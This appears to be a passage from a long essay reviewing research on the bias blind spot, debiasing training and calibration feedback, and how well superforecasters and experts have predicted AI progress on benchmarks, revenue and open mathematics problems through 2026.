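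These associations do not prove that stationery or courses changed anyone's prescribing, since doctors who already favoured a company's drugs may have been more willing to accept both. But if doctors could sense the industry's influence, those who felt it most should have prescribed differently from those who felt it least. The study found no sign of such a difference, so asking doctors whether they have been influenced may be a poor way to find out who has been.

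### Scientists

Scientists have more training than most people in guarding against error, and their methods include safeguards against their own expectations. In *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) report a preregistered survey of 11,050 researchers in Sweden. On average, the researchers rated themselves as better than others in their field at following good research practice, and their field as better than other fields. Both tendencies appeared in every academic field and were strongest in the medical sciences.

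Most researchers could be better than average if a few commit most of the serious breaches. But fields can't all follow good practice better than the others, so if medical researchers are right to claim this about their field, researchers elsewhere who claim it about their own fields must be overrating them.

The survey is only indirect evidence about the blind spot, because researchers can follow good research practice and still be biased. They can, for example, report every result honestly but interpret the results too favourably. The survey does suggest that people judge their whole discipline with some of the generosity they show themselves. Similarly, the forensic examiners worried less about their own speciality than about forensic science as a whole.

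### AI researchers and forecasters

None of these studies singled out AI researchers, AI forecasters or superforecasters. The Swedish survey probably reached some people who work on AI, since it covered all academic fields, but it asked about research practice, not forecasts. None of the studies measured the blind spot in the rationalist community, a loose movement centred on LessWrong whose members study reasoning errors and have long debated the risks of AI. The 2012 post shows that some members read West and colleagues' findings carefully, but not whether they rated their own biases any more accurately as a result.

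Any claim about AI forecasters and safety researchers therefore has to be inferred from studies of other people. The safest inference is that high ability does not remove the blind spot, which West and colleagues found among students and Mandel and colleagues found among adults with a wide range of education. But it would be a mistake to assume that brilliant researchers have very large blind spots. In Mandel and colleagues' first experiment, ability one standard deviation above the mean predicted a blind spot only about 0.2 points larger on a 7-point scale. Few people in these samples are likely to be as able as leading AI researchers, so even that modest trend may not continue at their level.

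The evidence on doctors is most relevant to people with a stake in what they are judging. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company has a reason to think its products are safe and valuable, and a safety researcher whose grants depend on concern about AI has a reason to think the danger is serious. Either may sincerely feel unaffected, as most of the trainee doctors did. That feeling is weak evidence that they are unbiased, but the doctors' example does not show that either is biased, or by how much.

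Unlike all of these professionals, forecasters who receive regular scores on hundreds of short-range questions find out how often they were mistaken. A doctor seldom learns whether a sales visit changed a prescription, and an examiner may never learn that an identification was wrong. But a superforecaster's good record on elections or economic statistics is not enough to predict how they would judge a dispute about AI in which they have already taken a side.

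A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could ask AI forecasters to rate their own susceptibility to particular biases and that of AI forecasters on average, including those who expect slower or faster progress than they do. They could then compare the ratings with the direction of each person's errors on resolved questions. A forecaster who rated their own wishful thinking low but repeatedly erred in the direction they had hoped for would have a blind spot in a fuller sense than a questionnaire alone can show.

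## Does knowing about bias and past failures make forecasts more accurate?

Many people who forecast AI have read about bias and can list failed predictions from earlier decades. How much this helps them depends on how they learned it. Warnings about a bias do very little on their own. Short courses in forecasting methods improve accuracy modestly. Calibration feedback, in which people receive scores on their own forecasts, sometimes works quickly, but it tends to produce a general rise or fall in confidence that may not suit other questions. Finding out that a prediction was wrong, without any score or method attached, teaches people less than one might hope.

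### Warnings

The easiest remedy is to tell people about a bias and ask them to avoid it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this on the feeling of having known something all along. In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information* (1976), people saw general-knowledge questions with the correct answer circled. They then stated the probability they would have assigned to that answer without being told it was right. Fischhoff compared their replies with the probabilities other people assigned without seeing the answers.

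People who had seen the answer to a question exaggerated what they would have known without it, especially when the answer was surprising. One question was whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese, and the correct answer was Chinese. People who hadn't seen the answer gave "Chinese" an average probability of 13%. Those who had seen it thought they would have given 32%.

In the last of three experiments, Fischhoff divided 109 volunteers into three groups. The first received no advice, and the second read a plea to work as hard as possible. The third read a description of the bias with an example, an explanation of why it happens, and advice to think about how the wrong answer might have seemed right. People in an earlier experiment who hadn't seen the answers gave the correct ones an average probability of 53%. After seeing the answers, the first two groups thought they would have given the correct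 ones 62% on average, and the third group thought 63%, so the advice made no difference.

A study of a mock legal case, described in the LessWrong post *Hindsight bias*, had a similar result, according to a reader's comment on the post. Among people who knew that a flood had happened, 57% judged a city negligent, compared with 56% of those who were also warned about hindsight bias.

Explaining calibration also does little to reduce overconfidence. In *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981) asked 71 people to answer 200 two-choice questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. About half first read brief instructions, and the rest read three pages on calibration, which contrasted a perfectly calibrated person with one who was right only 80% of the time when claiming certainty. The long instructions had no detectable effect. On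 average, people's stated probabilities exceeded their share of correct answers by about 10 percentage points, and 66 of the 71 were overconfident.

Deeper knowledge changes people's answers, but not always for the better. For *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff put 500 questions to eight people who knew the research on overconfidence well, including themselves. They compared these experts with 12 people from a state employment office and 15 people they had trained months earlier by giving them feedback on their calibration.

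| | Untrained people | People trained with feedback | Calibration experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given with complete certainty | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Share of those certain answers that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

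Overconfidence here is the average stated probability minus the percentage of correct answers, so a negative figure means underconfidence. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and the share of correct answers. Sensitivity to difficulty compares how much people's confidence rose from hard to easy questions with how much their accuracy rose, and a perfect score is 1.

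All eight experts were underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought the experts had overcorrected because they were determined not to be overconfident. Their calibration error did not differ significantly in size from the untrained group's, but it was in the opposite direction. There is some evidence that knowing about calibration made the experts underconfident. In an earlier test, 19 employees of a research institute, also psychologists of judgement and their staff, were severely overconfident. They were similar to the experts except that they knew nothing about calibration.

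The study included only eight experts and had no record of how each had performed before learning about overconfidence, so it can't show how common overcorrection is. But it illustrates a problem with correcting a bias without measuring it. A forecaster who reads that experts tend to be overconfident still doesn't know whether to lower a 90% forecast to 85% or to 60%.

### Training in a method

Fischhoff later proposed that, besides warning people about a bias, teachers could explain which way it pushes their judgements, give them feedback, and coach them at greater length. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, built all these steps into computer games that took about an hour. They also made half-hour videos with explanations, examples and advice, but no feedback.

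Each person played one game or watched one video. The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character when circumstances are responsible) and confirmation bias (seeking and reading evidence in ways that favour what one already believes). The second covered the habit of judging probability by resemblance to a typical case, the assumption that other people think as one does, and anchoring. Players made decisions on limited evidence, received feedback on how strongly they had shown each bias, and practised ways to avoid it.

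Immediately after training, the games reduced bias by at least 32% and the videos by at least 19%. When the researchers tested people again 8 or 12 weeks later, the reductions were still at least 24% for the games and 19% for the videos. People also improved on types of problem that the training had not covered.

The result for the bias blind spot is harder to interpret than the others because people can lower their score by rating themselves more modestly, without improving their judgment. The reductions in the other biases are stronger evidence of better thinking. Still, people have more reason to look for a bias in a test designed to reveal it than they usually do when making real decisions.

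Sellier and colleagues (2019) tested whether bias training affected a decision that students didn't know was part of an experiment. They gave 290 graduate students in three professional programmes a single training session with a game about confirmation bias. As part of a course, the students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Scheduling determined whether students had the training before or after the case. Those trained before it were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, which confirmed the initial hypothesis.

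The students' written explanations suggest that they did better because they were less one-sided in looking for support. That makes the result more convincing, but it comes from a single case, modelled on the *Challenger* launch. The better solution in that case was to hold back, so training that made students more cautious in general would also have helped them. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* argues that the result eases the worry that such training leads people to overcorrect, but acknowledges that a single field experiment needs replication in other areas. A second case in which the initial hypothesis was right would have been a better test for overcorrection.

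Choosing well in a business case is also different from putting a probability on a future event. The Good Judgment Project tested training on real forecasts by recruiting thousands of volunteers to predict world events in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The research team assigned some of them a short tutorial that taught them to start from reference classes and average their estimates when they had several, and warned them about common biases. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that the training improved both calibration and resolution over two years.

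Chang and colleagues reported on all four years in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). Although the tutorial took less than an hour, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's. That would improve a score of 0.20 to between 0.188 and 0.178. Practice and cognitive ability also contributed, largely independently of the training.

The tournament study by Chang and colleagues is some of the best evidence that teaching people a method makes their forecasts more accurate. They point out that many earlier experiments relied on students with little reason to master the task, or on single sessions that couldn't show whether gains would last. The tournament forecasters chose to take part, and their predictions covered months of real events. But the tutorial combined several lessons, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. The advice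 to begin with a reference class may have produced most of the improvement, and the part about biases may have added little.

The training also had favourable conditions. Tournament questions had clear answers, most of which arrived within months, and the forecasters received scores along the way. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) found that, over three years of the tournament, forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%, and that training reduced this further. Since overconfidence was already so low, training can't explain all of the good calibration. Nobody has shown that a similar tutorial improves forecasts about AI ten or twenty years ahead, which nobody could have scored yet.

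Skill in one area often fails to carry over to another. Morewedge and colleagues cite research showing that weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident on general-knowledge questions. They also describe philosophers trained in logic who showed the same preference reversals as other academics in similar moral dilemmas. Their explanation is that people often fail to see that a new problem has the same structure as a familiar one. Morewedge and colleagues' own training did carry over to unfamiliar problems, and the students in the *Challenger* case applied their training without a prompt, so transfer is possible but needs to be tested each time.

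### Scored feedback

Outcome feedback shows a forecaster whether each event happened. Calibration feedback pools many forecasts and shows, for example, that only 70% of the events the forecaster called 90% likely occurred. Calibration feedback should be easier to learn from, because one miss at 90% is consistent with perfect calibration.

In the classic study, *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran two experiments. People in the first attended 11 sessions, assessing 200 probabilities in each and then receiving detailed feedback. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. The second experiment cut the training to three sessions and produced the same pattern. Some of the improvement carried over to several related tasks, but none to two others.

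In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992), Benson and Önkal found a similar sudden improvement. Their participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced the tendency to state probabilities that were too high, but all of the change came between the second and third sessions. Outcome feedback had very little effect.

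A sudden improvement suggests that people learn a simple rule, such as "be less sure", and apply it to everything. Learning which judgements deserve confidence would probably take longer. The comparison of experts with trained and untrained people supports this interpretation. The trained group still had the lowest calibration error three to six months after training (a year for a minority), but they were no better than untrained people at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of the questions.

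People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If feedback teaches someone to lower every probability by the same amount, the correction will suit new questions only if they are about as hard as the old ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff acknowledged that their trained group may have been lucky, since the new test was about as difficult as the training. By this reasoning, an AI forecaster that had learned how confident to be about next month's test results could still be badly overconfident about the 2040s.

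These early experiments were also small. The researchers recruited a total of 24 participants for the two training studies of 1980 through personal contacts, and about a third already seemed well calibrated before training. Only 16 of the 24 agreed to take the later test, so its good results may be partly due to who came back.

Computers have made it possible to give calibration feedback to many more people. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded much research on AI safety, worked with developers on a calibration game for its staff and the public. The organisation's article *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes calibration as a rare example of a widely useful mental skill that people can improve dramatically in a short time. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains how its author designed points systems for the resulting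 app, aiming to give users a score after each prediction that would help them do better next time.

One of these systems, the Practical scoring rule, later failed to improve calibration in a large test. It is an easier-to-understand version of the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that penalizes confident errors especially severely. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) ran experiments with 610 and 871 people, who judged which of two urban areas had more inhabitants. One group received no feedback. A second group learned whether each answer was right and what percentage they had answered correctly in each block of questions. A third group received the same feedback, plus a Practical score for each answer, and was told after each block whether they had been overconfident or underconfident overall.

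Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. People who were more willing to consider evidence against their own views were better calibrated throughout, but they improved no more than others did. With nearly 1,500 participants, these experiments give more reason for doubt than the older successes give for optimism, but they don't directly contradict those successes. Martin and Mandel note that successful methods usually involve intensive sessions with experienced instructors, and they wanted to find out whether a cheaper version would work.

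An experiment from November 2026 had more success with a different signal. The novices in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* first judged 100 images of blood cells and learned the true cell type after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI system's prediction after each judgement. The system was about 94% accurate, and the researchers presented its predictions in three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw probabilities corrected to match its accuracy, and the last saw only the predicted cell type.

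In the final test without AI, only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities was better calibrated than at the start. The researchers also measured how over-extreme people's answers were, using the approximate relationship

log-odds of the true frequency = *α* × log-odds of the stated probability.

The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A person is over-extreme if their *α* is below 1. In the group that saw the cautious AI, the average *α* rose from 0.29 to 0.55, so participants were still overconfident, but much less so. Events that someone calls 95% likely happen about 70% of the time if their *α* is 0.29, and about 83% of the time if it is 0.55.

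This group did not learn which cells were hard to classify. The cautious probabilities contained information about this, but people seem to have copied only the system's general level of doubt. The well-calibrated version didn't help because an accurate system is rightly very sure of most answers, and these novices were already too sure of theirs. Copying a system's confidence could also do harm. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which people's confidence moved towards that of the AI system they worked with, which made the overconfident majority less well calibrated.

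The experiment tested novices on one visual task and measured the effect within the same session. Nobody yet knows whether the improvement lasts or would extend to experienced forecasters and questions about the future. Still, the experiment suggests that people can become better calibrated by working alongside someone less certain than they are, even if neither gains insight into particular cases.

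### Learning that one was wrong

Most people who make predictions never receive a calibration score. At best, they notice that something they expected did not happen. To learn from this, they have to remember what they predicted, accept that it was wrong, and change their later forecasts enough, and people have trouble with all three.

The first obstacle is that people misremember their forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes. Weeks or months later, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The US Central Intelligence Agency's Center for the Study of Intelligence reports in its guidance for analysts that 84% of the participants showed this bias, and that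 the distortion was larger after three to six months than after two weeks. People who rely on memory to check their forecasts may therefore underestimate their errors.

Writing forecasts down keeps people from misremembering what they predicted, but they can still explain a miss away. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), psychologist Philip Tetlock describes how experts on politics and economics defended their failed predictions. Some said they had been almost right, because the event had nearly happened. Experts who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, in which the separatists won more than 49% of the vote. Others said they were wrong only on timing and would soon be proved right. Some blamed an unforeseeable shock, or said that the conditions they had attached to their prediction were never met. Others called their error the right mistake to make, because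 the opposite error would have been more dangerous.

Any of these defences can be true. The Quebec vote was close, and even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes be surprised. But using the defences selectively is a sign of bias. An expert who calls a failed prediction almost right should be equally ready to call a successful one almost wrong, since narrow wins are about as common as narrow losses. Tetlock also asked some experts in advance how far they would change their minds if their predictions failed. When they did fail, the experts changed their minds less than they had said they would.

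The defence that a forecast was wrong only about timing needs particular care when the forecast is a date. Someone who predicts that a government will fall, and is wrong by a year, has still said something useful about its weakness, but a forecast of the year in which an AI system will reach some milestone is mostly a claim about timing. If forecasters move the date each time it passes, they never have to admit an error. Stating a probability for each year would let others hold them to their forecast.

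The richest data on how people respond to their own forecasting errors come from finance. A quarterly survey asked American finance executives to predict the return on the S&P 500 share index over the following year. They gave a best guess, a low figure that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% interval. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) analysed 14,800 forecasts from executives they could identify, many of whom had answered repeatedly.

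The executives' best guesses averaged 5.0%, which matched the actual average return over the period. But their 80% intervals contained the actual return only 31.5% of the time. The average interval was 14.3 percentage points wide, while one based on returns since 1950 would have been 40.6 points wide. The executives also didn't improve as a group. Their intervals contained the return 36.8% of the time in the surveys up to mid-2011 and 24.0% after that.

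All the executives surveyed in a given quarter were predicting the same number, so one surprising year could make hundreds of them miss at once. In the first quarter of 2008, none of the 280 respondents gave an interval wide enough to include the crash that followed. The decline after 2011 may reflect the market as much as the executives. The narrowness of their intervals compared with decades of past returns is better evidence about the executives, because it doesn't depend on any single year.

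Executives widened their intervals after a miss, but not by nearly enough. They added about 2 percentage points on average, from a starting width of 12.3. At that rate, they would have needed about 14 misses to reach the width that past returns implied, but their adjustments shrank. They added about 3 points after their first miss, and Boutros and colleagues estimate that by the ninth they added nothing. Those who began with the worst calibration also learned the least, widening their intervals by only 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for those who began with the best.

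Even these small changes may overstate how much the executives learned. Someone who happens to give an unusually narrow interval one year is more likely to miss, and would probably give a more typical, wider one the next year anyway. The same reasoning may help explain why executives narrowed their intervals after the return fell inside them.

Boutros and colleagues show that such slow learning can happen without excuse-making. Suppose an executive is convinced that share prices seldom move by more than a few per cent a year. If prices fall by 30%, the executive can sensibly treat the year as a freak event and adjust only slightly. Someone less sure how much prices vary would learn more from the same fall. In the researchers' model, people update their beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability, but those who start out too certain give new evidence too little weight. They grow more certain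 with experience, so they adjust even less after later misses.

Tetlock's experts and the finance executives may therefore have failed to learn for different reasons. Experts who make excuses might do better if they had to say in advance what would count as a miss. Executives who underestimate how much the market moves would benefit more from seeing their hit rate next to the 80% they had claimed. Either way, when forecasters admit they were wrong before, that is weak evidence that their present forecast is any better. Wider intervals or less extreme probabilities would be stronger evidence.

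### Can knowledge of bias make people worse?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, argued in the 2007 essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* that such knowledge can do harm. He recalls telling his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He quickly added that she should apply this to herself as well as to people she disagreed with. She replied that the finding was great and she would use it all the time.

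Yudkowsky argues that people look harder for flaws in arguments they dislike than in arguments they like, and that learning about overconfidence, confirmation bias and wishful thinking gives them more flaws to look for. If they search only their opponents' arguments, they will find new reasons to reject what they already rejected but none to doubt themselves, so they will become more confident but no more accurate. He therefore advised teachers to explain this danger before they teach any particular bias, although according to the LessWrong wiki's summary of his essay, even this knowledge can backfire.

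One objection is that people can misuse any knowledge in this way. An investor who wants to believe that a share will rise can use their understanding of the economy to explain away bad news, and nobody concludes that learning economics is harmful. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the essay gave a reason to think that knowledge of bias is different. It is much easier to misuse than mathematics, because one can plausibly accuse almost any opponent of some bias, and the accusation will weaken their position with an audience even if it is false.

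Yudkowsky relied on *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, in which Taber and Lodge (2006) asked students to judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students tended to rate arguments for their own side as stronger and to spend more effort attacking those for the other side. Those who knew more about politics showed more of this bias. Taber and Lodge suggested that their knowledge gave them more ways to counter opposing arguments.

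*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), a well-known later study, seemed to support the idea that mental skill makes partisan bias worse. Kahan and colleagues showed about 1,100 Americans a table of numbers that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers usually interpreted it correctly. When the same numbers were about gun control, people tended to get the answer that suited their politics, and the gap between the two sides was widest among those best with numbers.

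That last finding has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the US population. This fits Stanovich and colleagues' earlier conclusion that myside bias has little relation to intelligence.

None of these studies tested Yudkowsky's claim directly, because they measured political knowledge or skill with numbers, not knowledge of biases. The experiments on warnings and training are closer tests, and they show little sign of general harm. Fischhoff's warning didn't reduce hindsight bias, but it didn't make it noticeably worse either. Confirmation bias fell after people played Morewedge and colleagues' game, and the business students in the *Challenger* case reached better decisions. The calibration experts applied what they knew about overconfidence too strictly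 to themselves.

However, nobody in those experiments was arguing with an opponent or defending a public position. The experts were answering questions about city populations and had no reason to prefer any answer. Yudkowsky was describing people in an argument, who can easily use their knowledge of bias to dismiss the other side. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to teach only some people about biases, then compare how both groups judge arguments for and against views they already hold. His claim plausibly describes what can go wrong in a heated dispute, but the evidence doesn't show that learning about bias usually makes people less accurate.

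## How well have AI forecasters done, and were they too sure?

Since 2021, most AI forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare them. Some forecasts overestimated AI's effects on the wider world, and others underestimated them. It is harder to tell whether the forecasters were too sure of themselves. Most of the benchmark surprises happened because AI in general advanced faster than people expected, so they provide far fewer independent tests of calibration than the number of questions suggests.

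### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, and the organisers had them debate one another to test whether people with opposing views would change each other's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

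Four of these questions asked how well AI systems would do on difficult tests. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The fourth question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual result, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

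| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Domain experts did better on all four but worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

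Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it did not beat extrapolating the trend.

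The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, anyone who claims special insight into the next two or three years should be able to show that their forecasts are more accurate than extending past trends in a straight line.

The institute also checked whether the most accurate participants were more or less worried about human extinction and other long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither people who fear that AI will destroy humanity nor people who dismiss that fear can cite this tournament as evidence that their side forecasts better. With only 38 questions, a minority of them about AI, the test could easily have missed a modest link. The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general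 intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Four surprises or one?

If the four AI results were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be the product of their separate probabilities. For the superforecasters, that is

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031,

or about 1 in 32,000. For the domain experts, it is

0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.0020,

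or about 1 in 500. On these figures the superforecasters look wildly overconfident, and the experts appear to have given the combined outcome about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

But the results were not independent. Better training methods and more computing power tend to raise AI models' scores on many tests at once. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will progress quickly, causing all four results to happen, and a 90% chance that none of them will. This forecaster gives each result a 10% chance. Multiplying those four probabilities gives 1 in 10,000, but the forecaster thinks the chance of all four happening is 1 in 10.

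The published figures don't show how closely the participants thought the four results were linked. But four events can't all happen more often than the least likely of them, so the superforecasters' combined probability could have been at most 2.3%, and the experts' at most 8.6%. At those limits, the experts' figure is less than four times the superforecasters', rather than 65 times. The right comparison probably lies between these two ratios. Each percentage also summarises a whole group, so the products may not describe what any one participant believed.

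If the four results amount to roughly one surprise about the pace of AI, they are weak evidence about calibration. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will sometimes happen, and this may have been one of those times. Showing that the superforecasters were overconfident would require many surprises with separate causes. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the platforms' forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. Many of those questions must also share causes, but they allow a much better test of calibration than four results do.

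Anyone who underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2022 and has not revised that view will probably underestimate it again on the next batch of AI questions. If most forecasters do this, taking the median of their forecasts won't remove the error.

### Benchmarks and the wider world

Other forecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that scores on tests such as MATH landed in the extreme upper end of the ranges that both AI experts and superforecasters had thought possible. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated. Superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, were the furthest off.

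In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI, and 69 of its 111 questions had resolved by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out when all the questions were pooled, so the forecasts looked unbiased overall.

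Prieto also found a sign of overprecision. When a forecast was too high, the true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, four times as many outcomes should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. This result comes from only some of the 69 questions, so it is suggestive at best.

In a smaller Metaculus project from late 2019 and early 2020, AI safety experts made predictions alongside some of the site's top forecasters. It is one of the few scored records that include such experts. Of its 34 resolved questions, 23 had yes-or-no answers. Prieto found no evidence of bias in either direction, and very weak evidence that the participants were underconfident on the yes-or-no questions. Like most records of AI forecasts, this one is too small to judge the forecasters by.

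A more recent survey is easier to judge because all its deadlines have passed. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers. In the table, annualised revenue means a year's revenue at the current rate.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
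| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

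The respondents were close on most of the benchmarks. They had a good idea of how fast scores were rising, and they had to forecast only about a year ahead, compared with up to three years for the 2022 tournament participants. They were an unusual group, since AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did no better on the survey's questions than those who expected them later.

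The largest underestimate was for revenue. Part of the reason may be that the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents overestimated public concern, with a median forecast about three times the outcome. Some of the highest forecasts came from people who thought job losses or safety worries would make AI a leading political issue within the year.

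The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three linked questions are weak evidence. OpenAI's own decisions determined how these questions resolved, and a fourth, about persuasion, had no answer because the company dropped that category.

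A median forecast can be close to the outcome even if half the respondents were far too high and the other half far too low. An accurate median therefore doesn't show that individual respondents were accurate, or that they had sensible uncertainty ranges in mind.

### The expert panel and unsolved mathematics

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tries to build a longer record by asking the same people about AI every month. The panel includes 339 experts from industry, academia and other fields, and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. It began in mid-2025, so most of its forecasts can't be scored yet, but several early results show that its members underestimated how fast AI would advance.

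The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the longest software task an AI system would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Task length is the time a human expert would need, and the forecasts were based on estimates by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

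In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who has taken part in the panel, compared its other forecasts with what had happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most participants also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

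Panel members have since raised their expectations of AI slightly. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, they predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Small changes may be reasonable, since a system can do far better than expected on a mathematics test without changing society as much as electricity did.

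Forecasters' most striking misses have been in mathematics. In December 2024 a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054, Todd reports. The experts on LEAP's panel were more optimistic when asked a similar question. Murphy and colleagues report that they saw a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) dates their answers to between 18 August and 15 September 2025. AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, though Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

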